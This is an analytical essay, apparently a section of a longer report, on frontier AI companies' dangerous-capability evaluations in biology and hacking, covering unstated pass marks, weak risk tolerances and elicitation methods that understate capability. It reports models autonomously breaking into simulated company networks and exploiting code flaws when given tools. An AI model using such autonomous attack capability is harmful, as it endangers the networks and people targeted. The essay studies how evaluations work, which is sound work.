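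More seriously, the two groups disagreed about what the challenges show. For the second-hardest challenge, the three experts in the first group settled on 55% to 60%, while both experts in the other group chose 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The other group thought real malware development is messier than a puzzle and few criminals know how to use a model well. The companies and their critics disagree in nearly the same way, and here the disagreement changed the estimated uplift from 8 percentage points to more than 30.

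Murray and colleagues sensibly concluded from this that building more capture-the-flag challenges would not help, because the largest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in the real world. They recommended tests closer to the actual harm, including trials of how much a model helps human attackers. Their study is better evidence that such trials are needed than of how large the risk is.

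### What later models could do

After the disputed verdicts, OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. o3 had already scored 59% on professional challenges in April, so OpenAI had presumably changed the challenges or the scoring by August. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI warned in December that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cyber risk. By March 2026, the company had applied safeguards for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

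The UK AI Security Institute measured the change by how long its cyber tasks take human experts. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that rate continued, the length would have grown about 16-fold between o3's release in April 2025 and November 2026.

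Models also began to complete whole ranges. The AI Security Institute's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range.

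The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker to find. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both of these OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

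| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. This makes the result much stronger evidence about real attacks than a score on puzzles. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might not do the same.

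None of this shows that the 2025 verdicts were wrong. Those verdicts were about particular models, and OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", not below a threshold. The later results give the earlier verdicts some support. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than o3, failed Zero Energy every time, and Opus 4.6 on average got only halfway through the weaker network. o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would almost certainly have failed both. The companies were therefore probably right that these models could not carry out a serious attack alone, whatever the quality of their reasons. The ranges don't show how much the same models could have helped a human attacker, because no human took part.

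The results also show how quickly a correct verdict can become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it in every completed run. Tests with several levels of difficulty showed a more gradual improvement between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a set of challenges using real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the highest category. A company that relies on a single range may get no warning before a model passes it, which is an argument for alarms like Google DeepMind's that go off when a model can solve some but not all of the hardest challenges.

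## Results published without a stated pass mark

OpenAI never said how many professional hacking challenges o3 would have had to solve before the company called it dangerous, and the biology verdicts of 2025 had a similar gap. Critics object that a score supports a verdict only if readers know what score would have reversed it, and why. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test and its developer places it below the danger threshold. If the verdict would have changed at 65%, a slightly better prompt might have been enough to change it. If the verdict would have changed only at 95%, readers can reasonably ask why a model that scores 90% is harmless. If no score would have changed the verdict, the test played no part in it.

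A company can fail to meet this demand in three ways:

- It publishes no pass mark, so readers can't tell how close the model came.
- It publishes a pass mark without a reason, so readers can't tell whether the mark is in the right place.
- It publishes several pass marks without a rule for combining them, so it can decide after seeing the results which tests count.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no pass marks for their biology tests in mid-2025. Anthropic published many, but explained few of them and gave no rule for combining them.

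### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI reported four biology tests of o3 in April 2025. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 did well on one and matched or substantially outperformed experts on the other three. The results that OpenAI published are more mixed, because the company compared the model with experts in several ways:

| Test | Experts' score | o3's result |
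|---|---|---|
| Written questions on five stages of making a biological threat | Not given | Above 20% at every stage (helpful-only version) |
| Virology troubleshooting, one correct answer per question | Average 40% | Above the average |
| Correcting a faulty laboratory procedure, written answers | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below the consensus; only the helpful-only version with internet access beat the median |
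| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |

The consensus score is presumably what the experts would get by pooling their answers. The strongest version of o3 scored at least as high as the typical expert on all three tests that had a human comparison, but below the consensus on both tests for which OpenAI reported one. Whether it passed therefore depends on which mark OpenAI used, and either would be defensible. A novice who could consult the equal of a typical PhD scientist would gain a great deal, but making a virus may take the combined knowledge of a team. OpenAI did not say which comparison it used, if any. Its framework provides for "indicative thresholds" fixed in advance, so OpenAI may have had marks that it chose not to publish.

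OpenAI's stated reason for its verdict doesn't depend on the test scores. It concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that this risk was limited because such experts already know a lot. The threshold is about novices, though, and they can ask the model the same questions. OpenAI needed evidence that novices couldn't ask the right questions or use the answers, and none of the four tests measured this. OpenAI also described its models as "on the cusp" of the threshold, which is hard to know without some idea of what test scores would correspond to it.

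OpenAI could have given a better explanation. Every model it tested on virology troubleshooting beat the average expert, including the older GPT-4o. If OpenAI was right that GPT-4o was not dangerous, then beating the average expert on this test can't be enough to put a model over the threshold. Saying so would have shown readers how to discount one of o3's best results and led them to ask what result would be enough.

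### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind gave readers even less information for interpreting its results. *Gemini 2.5*, its technical report on that model family, contains six multiple-choice results: one for virology questions, three for parts of LAB-Bench, and two for the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. Google ran each test 100 times with the answer options shuffled and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored significantly higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all six. It compared the scores only with those of its own older models, although human scores were available for at least some of the questions. LAB-Bench includes human scores, and OpenAI had reported an expert average for virology questions in a similar format.

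These were in effect rule-out tests, since Google wrote that the questions cover knowledge that is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. But readers can't tell whether Google thought Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed them, which would have supported the verdict, or had passed them, which would mean the verdict rested on other evidence.

The explanation of the verdict suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed. Google asked open-ended questions about separate steps of a longer process, and experts assessed the answers in words instead of scores. They found many answers detailed and accurate, and some "potentially actionable", but the model did not "consistently or completely" help a user through all the key bottlenecks. Google did not publish the questions or say how many there were, how many experts assessed the answers, or how often a model would have to succeed to count as consistent.

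This explanation is a rough pass mark, but it requires more than the threshold does. The threshold was a "substantial increase" in a low-resourced actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event, which partial help could provide. Suppose an attack has five bottlenecks and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raised the chance to 90% at two of the bottlenecks would raise the overall chance to about 10%, more than tripling it. The novice would still have a 50% chance of failing at each of the other three, so the model would not have completely enabled progress.

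Google DeepMind's alert thresholds partly make up for this. The company sets them "significantly below" its critical levels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently did not reach the one for biology, so Google was claiming that the model was still some distance from the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the biology alert threshold that November without reaching the critical level, which fits the claim. But the alert thresholds are internal, so readers could not see how far short of the biology threshold Gemini 2.5 Pro fell.

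### Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic published far more marks. These are its tests for the threshold that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below and that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Probing by experts | None, only a written judgement | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially more risk in some areas |
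| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out danger, above 80% indicates it | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
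| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Not reached | Reached on three |

Sonnet 4 stayed below the mark on four tests, exceeded it on one and scored between two marks on another. Whether these results put it below the threshold depends on the rule for combining them. If a model must stay below every mark that rules out danger, Sonnet 4 failed, because it exceeded the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test and scored above 50% on both long virology tasks. Sonnet 4 passed if staying below most of the marks is enough, but Opus 4 would then have passed too, since it stayed below the same four marks, and Anthropic decided it could not clear Opus 4.

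The only stated mark that separates the two models is 80% on the long virology tasks, which Opus 4 exceeded on the first task and Sonnet 4 did not. Anthropic may have based its decisions on this result and the experts' judgement. That would be a sensible rule, but it would mean that Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 because the tests had not shown it to be dangerous, whereas its policy requires strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous skills. Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" on these tasks, although it also said that a score between 50% and 80% calls for additional evaluation. The other tests may have served as that evaluation, but Anthropic did not say so. Even the reader of Stein-Perlman's post who defended Anthropic's very high marks could not understand why the company thought one model might be dangerous and the other not.

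Staff at Deloitte with biosecurity experience wrote the 33 weapons knowledge questions, and outside experts marked the models' answers by hand. Anthropic compared the marks with those of people who had taken the test in the summer of 2024, including specialists with PhDs. It would have considered the threshold reached if a model matched or beat the specialists on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27.

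Stein-Perlman called this mark "absurd" too, and it may be too high. A model as good as the experts would be expected to do better than them on about half the questions, or roughly 17 out of 33. If each comparison were a coin toss, such a model would reach 27 about once in 6,000 tests. The mark therefore seems to require a model to be much better than an expert. But Anthropic's threshold is about help for people with a basic technical background, who might gain a lot from an adviser only as good as an expert.

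The questions cover specific steps on the way to a weapon, and an attacker may need to get nearly all of them right, which could justify requiring expert-level answers at nearly every step. But when the marking is noisy, a model at expert level will still lose many of the comparisons by chance, and Anthropic itself said that the hand marking made the scores unreliable. The calculation is also rough, because a tie counts in the model's favour and Anthropic does not define "expert performance". If it meant the best expert on each question, 17 would be a more impressive score.

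Whatever the right pass mark, this test did little to support the verdict on Sonnet 4. Opus 4 got the same score, and two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, each got 18.

Anthropic treated two public tests in opposite ways. It set the Virology Capabilities Test aside as saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had passed the mark. It had already called LAB-Bench saturated when it released Sonnet 3.7, and had written that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic used LAB-Bench again for Claude 4 and reported that the models were below the mark, without mentioning its earlier statement. Both choices made the results look more reassuring, though nothing shows that Anthropic made them for that reason.

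The LAB-Bench pass mark itself is also odd. Opus 4 reached human level on laboratory procedures, DNA sequences and cloning, and fell short only because it was poor at reading scientific figures. A person using the model could often read the figures without its help. Anthropic gave no reason for requiring all four skills.

The pass mark for evading DNA screening is much better because its importance is clear. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, so a model that could produce a workable design and get it past several screening methods would have removed a real obstacle. The models did one or the other, but never both. This result is easier to interpret than 17 out of 33, even though Anthropic gave no percentage.

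### Why the frameworks don't supply the marks

If a company wants a reason for a pass mark, the natural place to look is its safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, judged twelve frameworks by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In those industries, companies are supposed to reason from the harm they will accept to something they can measure:

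1. The company sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. An invented example is a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills more than 100 people.
2. It chooses a key risk indicator, which is something measurable that rises with the risk, and sets the level at which it must act. For an AI company this could be a score on a biology test.
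3. It chooses a key control indicator, which measures how well its protections work, and sets the level they must reach. For example, fewer than 1% of attempts to get around the model's refusals might succeed.
4. It shows that protections at that level would keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. If it can't achieve them, it stops development or release until it can.

A pass mark is the level set for the risk indicator, and the risk tolerance justifies that level. A company without a risk tolerance can still choose a mark, but will struggle to explain why it is not ten points higher or lower.

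The frameworks scored poorly on this part of the study:

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Cohere (lowest overall) | 8% | 5% | Below 10% |

No company stated its risk tolerance as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI came closer than most by quantifying severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not give the probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk indicators.

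OpenAI promises in its framework to set "thresholds we can measure", and says it tracks only dangers for which it can find tests that closely follow the potential for harm. The Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks and found no clear mapping from either OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds to particular tests. OpenAI's 2025 system cards therefore had little basis for judging results. They could report that experts scored 22.1%, but the company had not settled how much risk it would accept or how a test score related to that risk.

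A stated pass mark can still be a poor measure of risk. In August 2025 xAI set a limit for biological and chemical risk that requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The Future of Life Institute noted that the limit is not tied to any specific threat scenario. The limit also measures how often the model refuses, which shows little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

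The scores have limits as evidence. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a standard that no AI company yet meets, and acknowledged that low results may be natural in such a young field. They also scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company that finished third. These limits cast little doubt on the finding about risk tolerance, because readers can check that the frameworks contain no stated probability of severe harm.

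### A complete pass mark for one test

The marks for Anthropic's long virology tasks have a sensible form, with one score that rules out danger, another that indicates it, and a middle range that calls for more evidence. But Anthropic gives no reason for setting the marks where it did. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a company could arrive at the 50% mark.

The company decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people. It estimates that without the model, the yearly chance of such an attack by people with basic training is 1 in 5,000. If the model does not tempt more people to try, then

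added risk = risk without the model × (uplift − 1)

so the company can accept an uplift of up to 1.5×, since 1/5,000 × 0.5 = 1/10,000.

Next the company needs to connect uplift to the test. Suppose that in its earlier trials, people using models that scored about 70% on the virology tasks succeeded at comparable harmless work about 1.5 times as often as people without a model. That would put the mark at 70%, but the company should set it lower because a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman recommends adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how much better the model would do with better methods. A buffer of 20 points would lower the mark to 50%.

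Finally, still before running the tests, the company writes down how it will act on the results. If the model scores below 50% on both tasks, the company treats it as below the threshold. If the model scores 50% or above on either, the company adds the stronger protections unless a trial with human participants puts the top of the estimated range for uplift below 1.5×.

Under this rule, Sonnet 4's scores of 55% and 63.5% would have triggered the protections or a trial. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would not have cleared the model afterwards, because the estimated range for a typical task reached 2.62×. A company with a higher tolerance could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same results, and readers would have known which part of its reasoning to dispute.

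The weakest part is the link between the score and uplift. Nobody has good data for it, and experts disagreed widely when SaferAI asked them to make a similar estimate for hacking. A company could still publish its best guess and explain how it arrived at it. Anthropic had a probabilistic model for this purpose, so it had apparently done part of the work.

### What the companies can reply

**Fixed marks go out of date.** Models now pass tests within months that their designers expected to last for years, so a company that wrote permanent marks into its framework might soon have to choose between a pointless rule and an embarrassing amendment. It can avoid this by setting new marks for each release, as long as it does so before it sees the scores and explains any change. Anthropic's judgement that the Virology Capabilities Test was saturated would have been more convincing if it had come before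 Claude 4 passed the mark.

xAI's case suggests that pass marks can be informative even when a company abandons them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then the company had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. Outsiders could notice this only because xAI had published the draft.

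Keeping a test's questions secret largely prevents a developer from training a model to fail them, or to pass them without having the wider skill, even if the pass mark is published. Google keeps its questions from the team that develops the model, and OpenAI never published its tacit knowledge test, so either company could have said that it would change its verdict at, say, 75% without giving much away. A more serious worry is that a company that knows the mark will stop trying to improve the model's score while the score is safely below it, but this can happen even if the mark is secret.

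Anthropic says that it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, and shares its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. It also keeps a list of capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections, which it shares only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. Sensitivity is the only reply that partly answers the demand for a stated reason, because explaining why a skill matters may reveal which step of making a weapon is hardest, and an attacker could use that.

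Secrecy can't explain all the gaps, however. Anthropic had already published the mark of 27 out of 33, and it could have explained why it chose 80% without discussing any of the questions. Google DeepMind could have added human scores to its charts without helping anyone build a weapon. If a reason is too dangerous to publish, the company could let outside specialists read it and publish whether they agree.

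According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic prefers the flexibility of making an affirmative case for each model to using evaluations that its board has approved in advance. Anthropic has also admitted that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". For some tests, judgement is plainly better than a rule that turns a score into a verdict. For example, nobody had yet measured how well people do on Anthropic's creative biology questions, and Anthropic openly treated the results as weak evidence.

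A company that relies on an overall argument instead of a pass mark should say which tests it relied on most, why it set the others aside, and what results would have refuted the argument. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic mainly pointed out that the model had improved less than Opus 4 and that Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. Those comparisons support the verdict only if Sonnet 3.7 was safely below the threshold, and Anthropic did not say how far below it was.

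### Pass marks in 2026

The companies have published more since then, but their pass marks are not much clearer. Google DeepMind now reports tests under its framework in a separate document, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and it issued another version of the framework in April 2026, according to its *Frontier safety* page. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still advised Google DeepMind and OpenAI to make their thresholds measurable, and advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

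Comparisons between models and people have become easier to find. When SecureBio tested an unreleased OpenAI model in 2026, it compared the model's scores with those of human specialists, which Google DeepMind had not done for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The specialists often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison is less exact than it looks. Readers also can't tell from it how far above the specialists a model would have to score to change anyone's verdict.

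Anthropic relied less on scores to reach verdicts on its newest models than it did for Sonnet 4. MCNAIR reviewed the company's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed that the model probably could not, but objected that the conclusion depended too heavily on the subjective judgement of a few people. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also found no new automated tests for this threshold since May 2026, and urged Anthropic and outside groups to develop some.

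Better automated tests would help, but a verdict based on judgement can also have something like a pass mark. Anthropic's experts faulted the model for poor strategic judgement, a lack of expert-level ideas and badly calibrated technical advice. The company could state beforehand which of these criticisms its experts would have to withdraw, and how many experts would have to do so, before it changed the verdict.

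## How testing methods can understate what a model can do

A pass mark is less useful when the score compared with it is inaccurate. Stein-Perlman complained that poor elicitation made the companies' scores too low. Testers may leave out a tool that a task requires, let a model give up early, or mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he pointed out that real users can fix such problems.

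Poor elicitation mostly lowers scores, because models rarely pass a hard test by accident but can fail one they are capable of passing if they lack a tool such as a calculator. This weakens below-threshold verdicts most, since they depend on the model failing. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would have. On that estimate, a carelessly run test could make a new model seem no more capable than a much older one.

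### Tools and room to reason

The clearest example of a test understating a model's ability comes from hacking. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. In one test, a model was given the source code of a program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets someone write more data into a slot of memory than it can hold, and had to supply an input that exploited the flaw. Meta instructed the model to give only the input, with no reasoning before it. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 5%.

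Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought this was unrealistically difficult, since human researchers try something, see what happens and try again. They let models reason at length and gave them a code browser, Python for exact calculations, and a debugger, which reveals what a program is doing as it runs. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software checked whether it had succeeded. They also repeated Meta's original test. These are the average scores, which include partial credit:

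| Model | Meta's method, 1 attempt | Meta's method, 20 attempts | With tools and reasoning, 1 attempt | With tools and reasoning, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 2% | 40% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 1% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, tools and reasoning mattered far more than extra attempts. Prompt wording also mattered. When Glazunov and Brand explicitly told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit a flaw, its score over 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72%.

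Stein-Perlman cites the rise from 5% to 100% as an example of Meta's "extremely poor elicitation". The figures are right, but Glazunov and Brand did not retest any of Meta's models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing over 20 attempts because smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence. Meta's models of the time might have gained just as little. The experiment therefore discredits Meta's method but does not show how much Meta underestimated its own models.

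It also doesn't show that any of these models was dangerous. Stein-Perlman wrote that the model in this example was not, and that he was objecting to Meta's reasoning. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to security researchers' daily work. That progress came quickly. In November 2024, five months after Glazunov and Brand published their experiment, Google announced that its team had used a system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, as Willison describes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. Specialists had built the system, so an amateur might not have been able to do the same, but nobody could have told from a score of 1% that the model could contribute to such work at all.

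More reasoning does not always improve a model's score. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on four parts of LAB-Bench with different amounts of thinking time, and only the score for laboratory procedures improved. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests with Deep Think, a mode for longer reasoning, than without it. Testers therefore have to try several settings and report the best result. Tools can also inflate a score. For example, OpenAI's deep research model found solutions to hacking challenges online.

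### Repeated attempts

Allowing more attempts can raise a score without any change to the model. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 96% chance in 30. A company that allows one attempt might report that the model usually fails the task, while a company that allows 30 would almost certainly record a success.

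People often mistakenly apply this formula to an average score. Suppose two models each score 10% on 100 challenges with one attempt at each. One has a 10% chance at every challenge, so with 30 attempts it should solve about 96. The other always solves the same ten and lacks the skills for the rest, so it still solves ten. Real tests fall somewhere in between. In another part of CyberSecEval 2, where models had to make a program crash, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32% with one attempt, using Meta's prompt and an improved crash detector. The formula would predict nearly 100% with 20 attempts, but Glazunov and Brand measured 42%.

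Attempts also aren't independent if a model can learn from earlier ones, which makes later ones more likely to succeed, or if a defender notices a failure and blocks the next attempt.

Whether several attempts are realistic depends mainly on how easily an attacker can recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run it on their own computer and see at once from a crash that an input worked, so 30 attempts require little more than computing time. Against a live network, failed attempts may alert the defenders. In biology, an attacker who gets 30 laboratory procedures from a model, only one of which works, may need months to find out which. A score based on the best of 30 answers would greatly overstate how much the model helped this person.

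Testers can avoid that problem by taking the model's most common answer instead of its best one, which an attacker could also do without knowing any biology. OpenAI did this with multiple-choice biology questions, using 32 attempts per question. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, it will almost certainly be right at least once in 32 attempts, but its most common answer will be wrong.

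Another argument for counting rare successes, even when attackers could not pick them out, is that they suggest the ability is present and that better prompts or a little training might make it reliable. Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at AI research tasks because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Stein-Perlman agreed with this reasoning and objected that Anthropic and OpenAI later allowed only one attempt at such tasks.

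That choice could affect a verdict. To judge whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 could automate research, Anthropic set a mark of 50% on hard software engineering tasks. The model scored 23%. If it had a 23% chance at every task, three independent attempts at each would have raised its score to 54%. The tasks surely varied in difficulty, so the real increase would have been smaller, but readers can't tell whether ten attempts would have put the model over the mark.

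Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks that each take a person several hours. According to Stein-Perlman, the company first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to give the model several attempts and got about 0.72. RE-Bench grades each attempt relative to human solutions. As a rough comparison, on a test that marked each attempt right or wrong, about eight independent attempts would produce the same rise. The higher figure is probably the better guide to the model's usefulness, because a researcher can run several versions of a program and keep the best.

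### Refusals

A model scores zero on any question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. If a model could answer 70% of a test correctly but refuses 40% of the questions, it will score about 42%. An attacker who bypasses the refusals could still get correct answers to most of that 70%.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's knowledge can differ from its willingness to answer. They had no access to models without safety training, so they estimated knowledge with chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the original questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than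 15%. A tester who used only the dangerous versions could have concluded that o1 knew very little chemistry.

Companies can largely avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, though they may have to build one for the purpose, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out. OpenAI's results for o3 suggest that the effort is worthwhile. If OpenAI had tested only the released version, o3 would have looked weaker than the typical expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

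Bowen and colleagues also want companies to test the finished model, since a helpful-only version can't show whether the safeguards work. But if a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the helpful-only result is the relevant one. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only tests of the finished model. In its Summer 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute advised Google DeepMind to publish results for models without guardrails.

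### Extra training

Even a helpful-only model with good tools may fall short of what the same model could do after further training on a particular task. Adler argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (March 2025) that companies should train special versions to find out how far they can push a dangerous ability, such as designing a new biological weapon. Otherwise, they learn little about what the model could do if someone else trained it for that purpose. He wrote that only OpenAI, his former employer, had committed to such tests, and that he had found little evidence that it was following through.

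Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on early plans for dangerous-capability tests, replied that he had raised the same point in 2022. He had thought the tests would be "worse than useless" if they never included extra training. His colleagues agreed that they would add it eventually and settled for weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, he was surprised that extra training was still not normal practice.

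Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because people keep building better software around the model afterwards. Adler mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test even those.

Leaving extra training out of a test matters most when attackers can readily train the model themselves. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power and suitable data can do so. If the company keeps the weights secret, most attackers have to use the model as it is, and testing a specially trained version would overstate what they could achieve. It would still help show what could happen if someone stole the weights. Companies have to guard such versions closely, because a model trained to be good at designing weapons is itself a hazard.

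### The gap on RE-Bench

Stein-Perlman's third example is a gap in scores that nobody has fully explained. When Anthropic tested two models on part of RE-Bench, the newer version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.21 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. But METR had previously got the older model to score 0.51 on the same tasks. The 0.30 difference between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

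Anthropic replied that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in internal infrastructure, and that it aimed to reduce those differences. This may be true, but it does not explain which differences mattered. METR might have used better software, given the model more time or counted the results differently. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse and allowed that there might be a good reason, but thought the company should explain either way. Without an explanation, the small improvement from one model to the next is hard to interpret, because both might have scored much higher under METR's conditions.

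The gap is more troubling because Anthropic described careful elicitation for its AI research tests. It gave the model tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them, and tried ways for the model to reflect on its work and store notes. Without METR's published result, readers would have had no reason to suspect a problem. A good description of elicitation is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with an independent attempt at the same test.

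Two of the three examples, the RE-Bench gap and Google DeepMind's recalculation, concern AI research, which has separate thresholds. The third concerns hacking, but Meta's method was much cruder than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic used for their 2025 cyber verdicts. The examples establish that a company's choice of method can change a score by more than a new generation of model does. But Stein-Perlman cherry-picked them, so they do not support his broader claim that reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than the true ones.

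Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 compare well with these examples. The company used a helpful-only model when one was available, let models think at length, selected the best of several answers and provided tools for its automated tests. One exception was LAB-Bench, where the model had no search or bioinformatics tools. Too few attempts is an unlikely explanation for the medium network challenges that Claude Opus 4 failed. Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each challenge, and a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all 30 only about 4% of the time.

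### What companies disclosed in 2025

The Summer 2025 Index compared what seven companies had disclosed about their elicitation. Three of them, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had reported no tests for the models concerned. The Future of Life Institute recorded the following for the other four:

| Company and model | Attempts | Tools | Helpful-only model | Extra training for specific tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
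| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 30 for hacking challenges, 5 for long virology tasks | Described for several tests | Tested | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, o3 | 12 for hacking challenges, often 1 for AI self-improvement, most common of 32 answers for multiple-choice biology | Described for several tests | Tested | None reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
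| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last column bears out Adler's complaint. Even OpenAI, which had committed itself to testing specially trained versions, reported none for o3.

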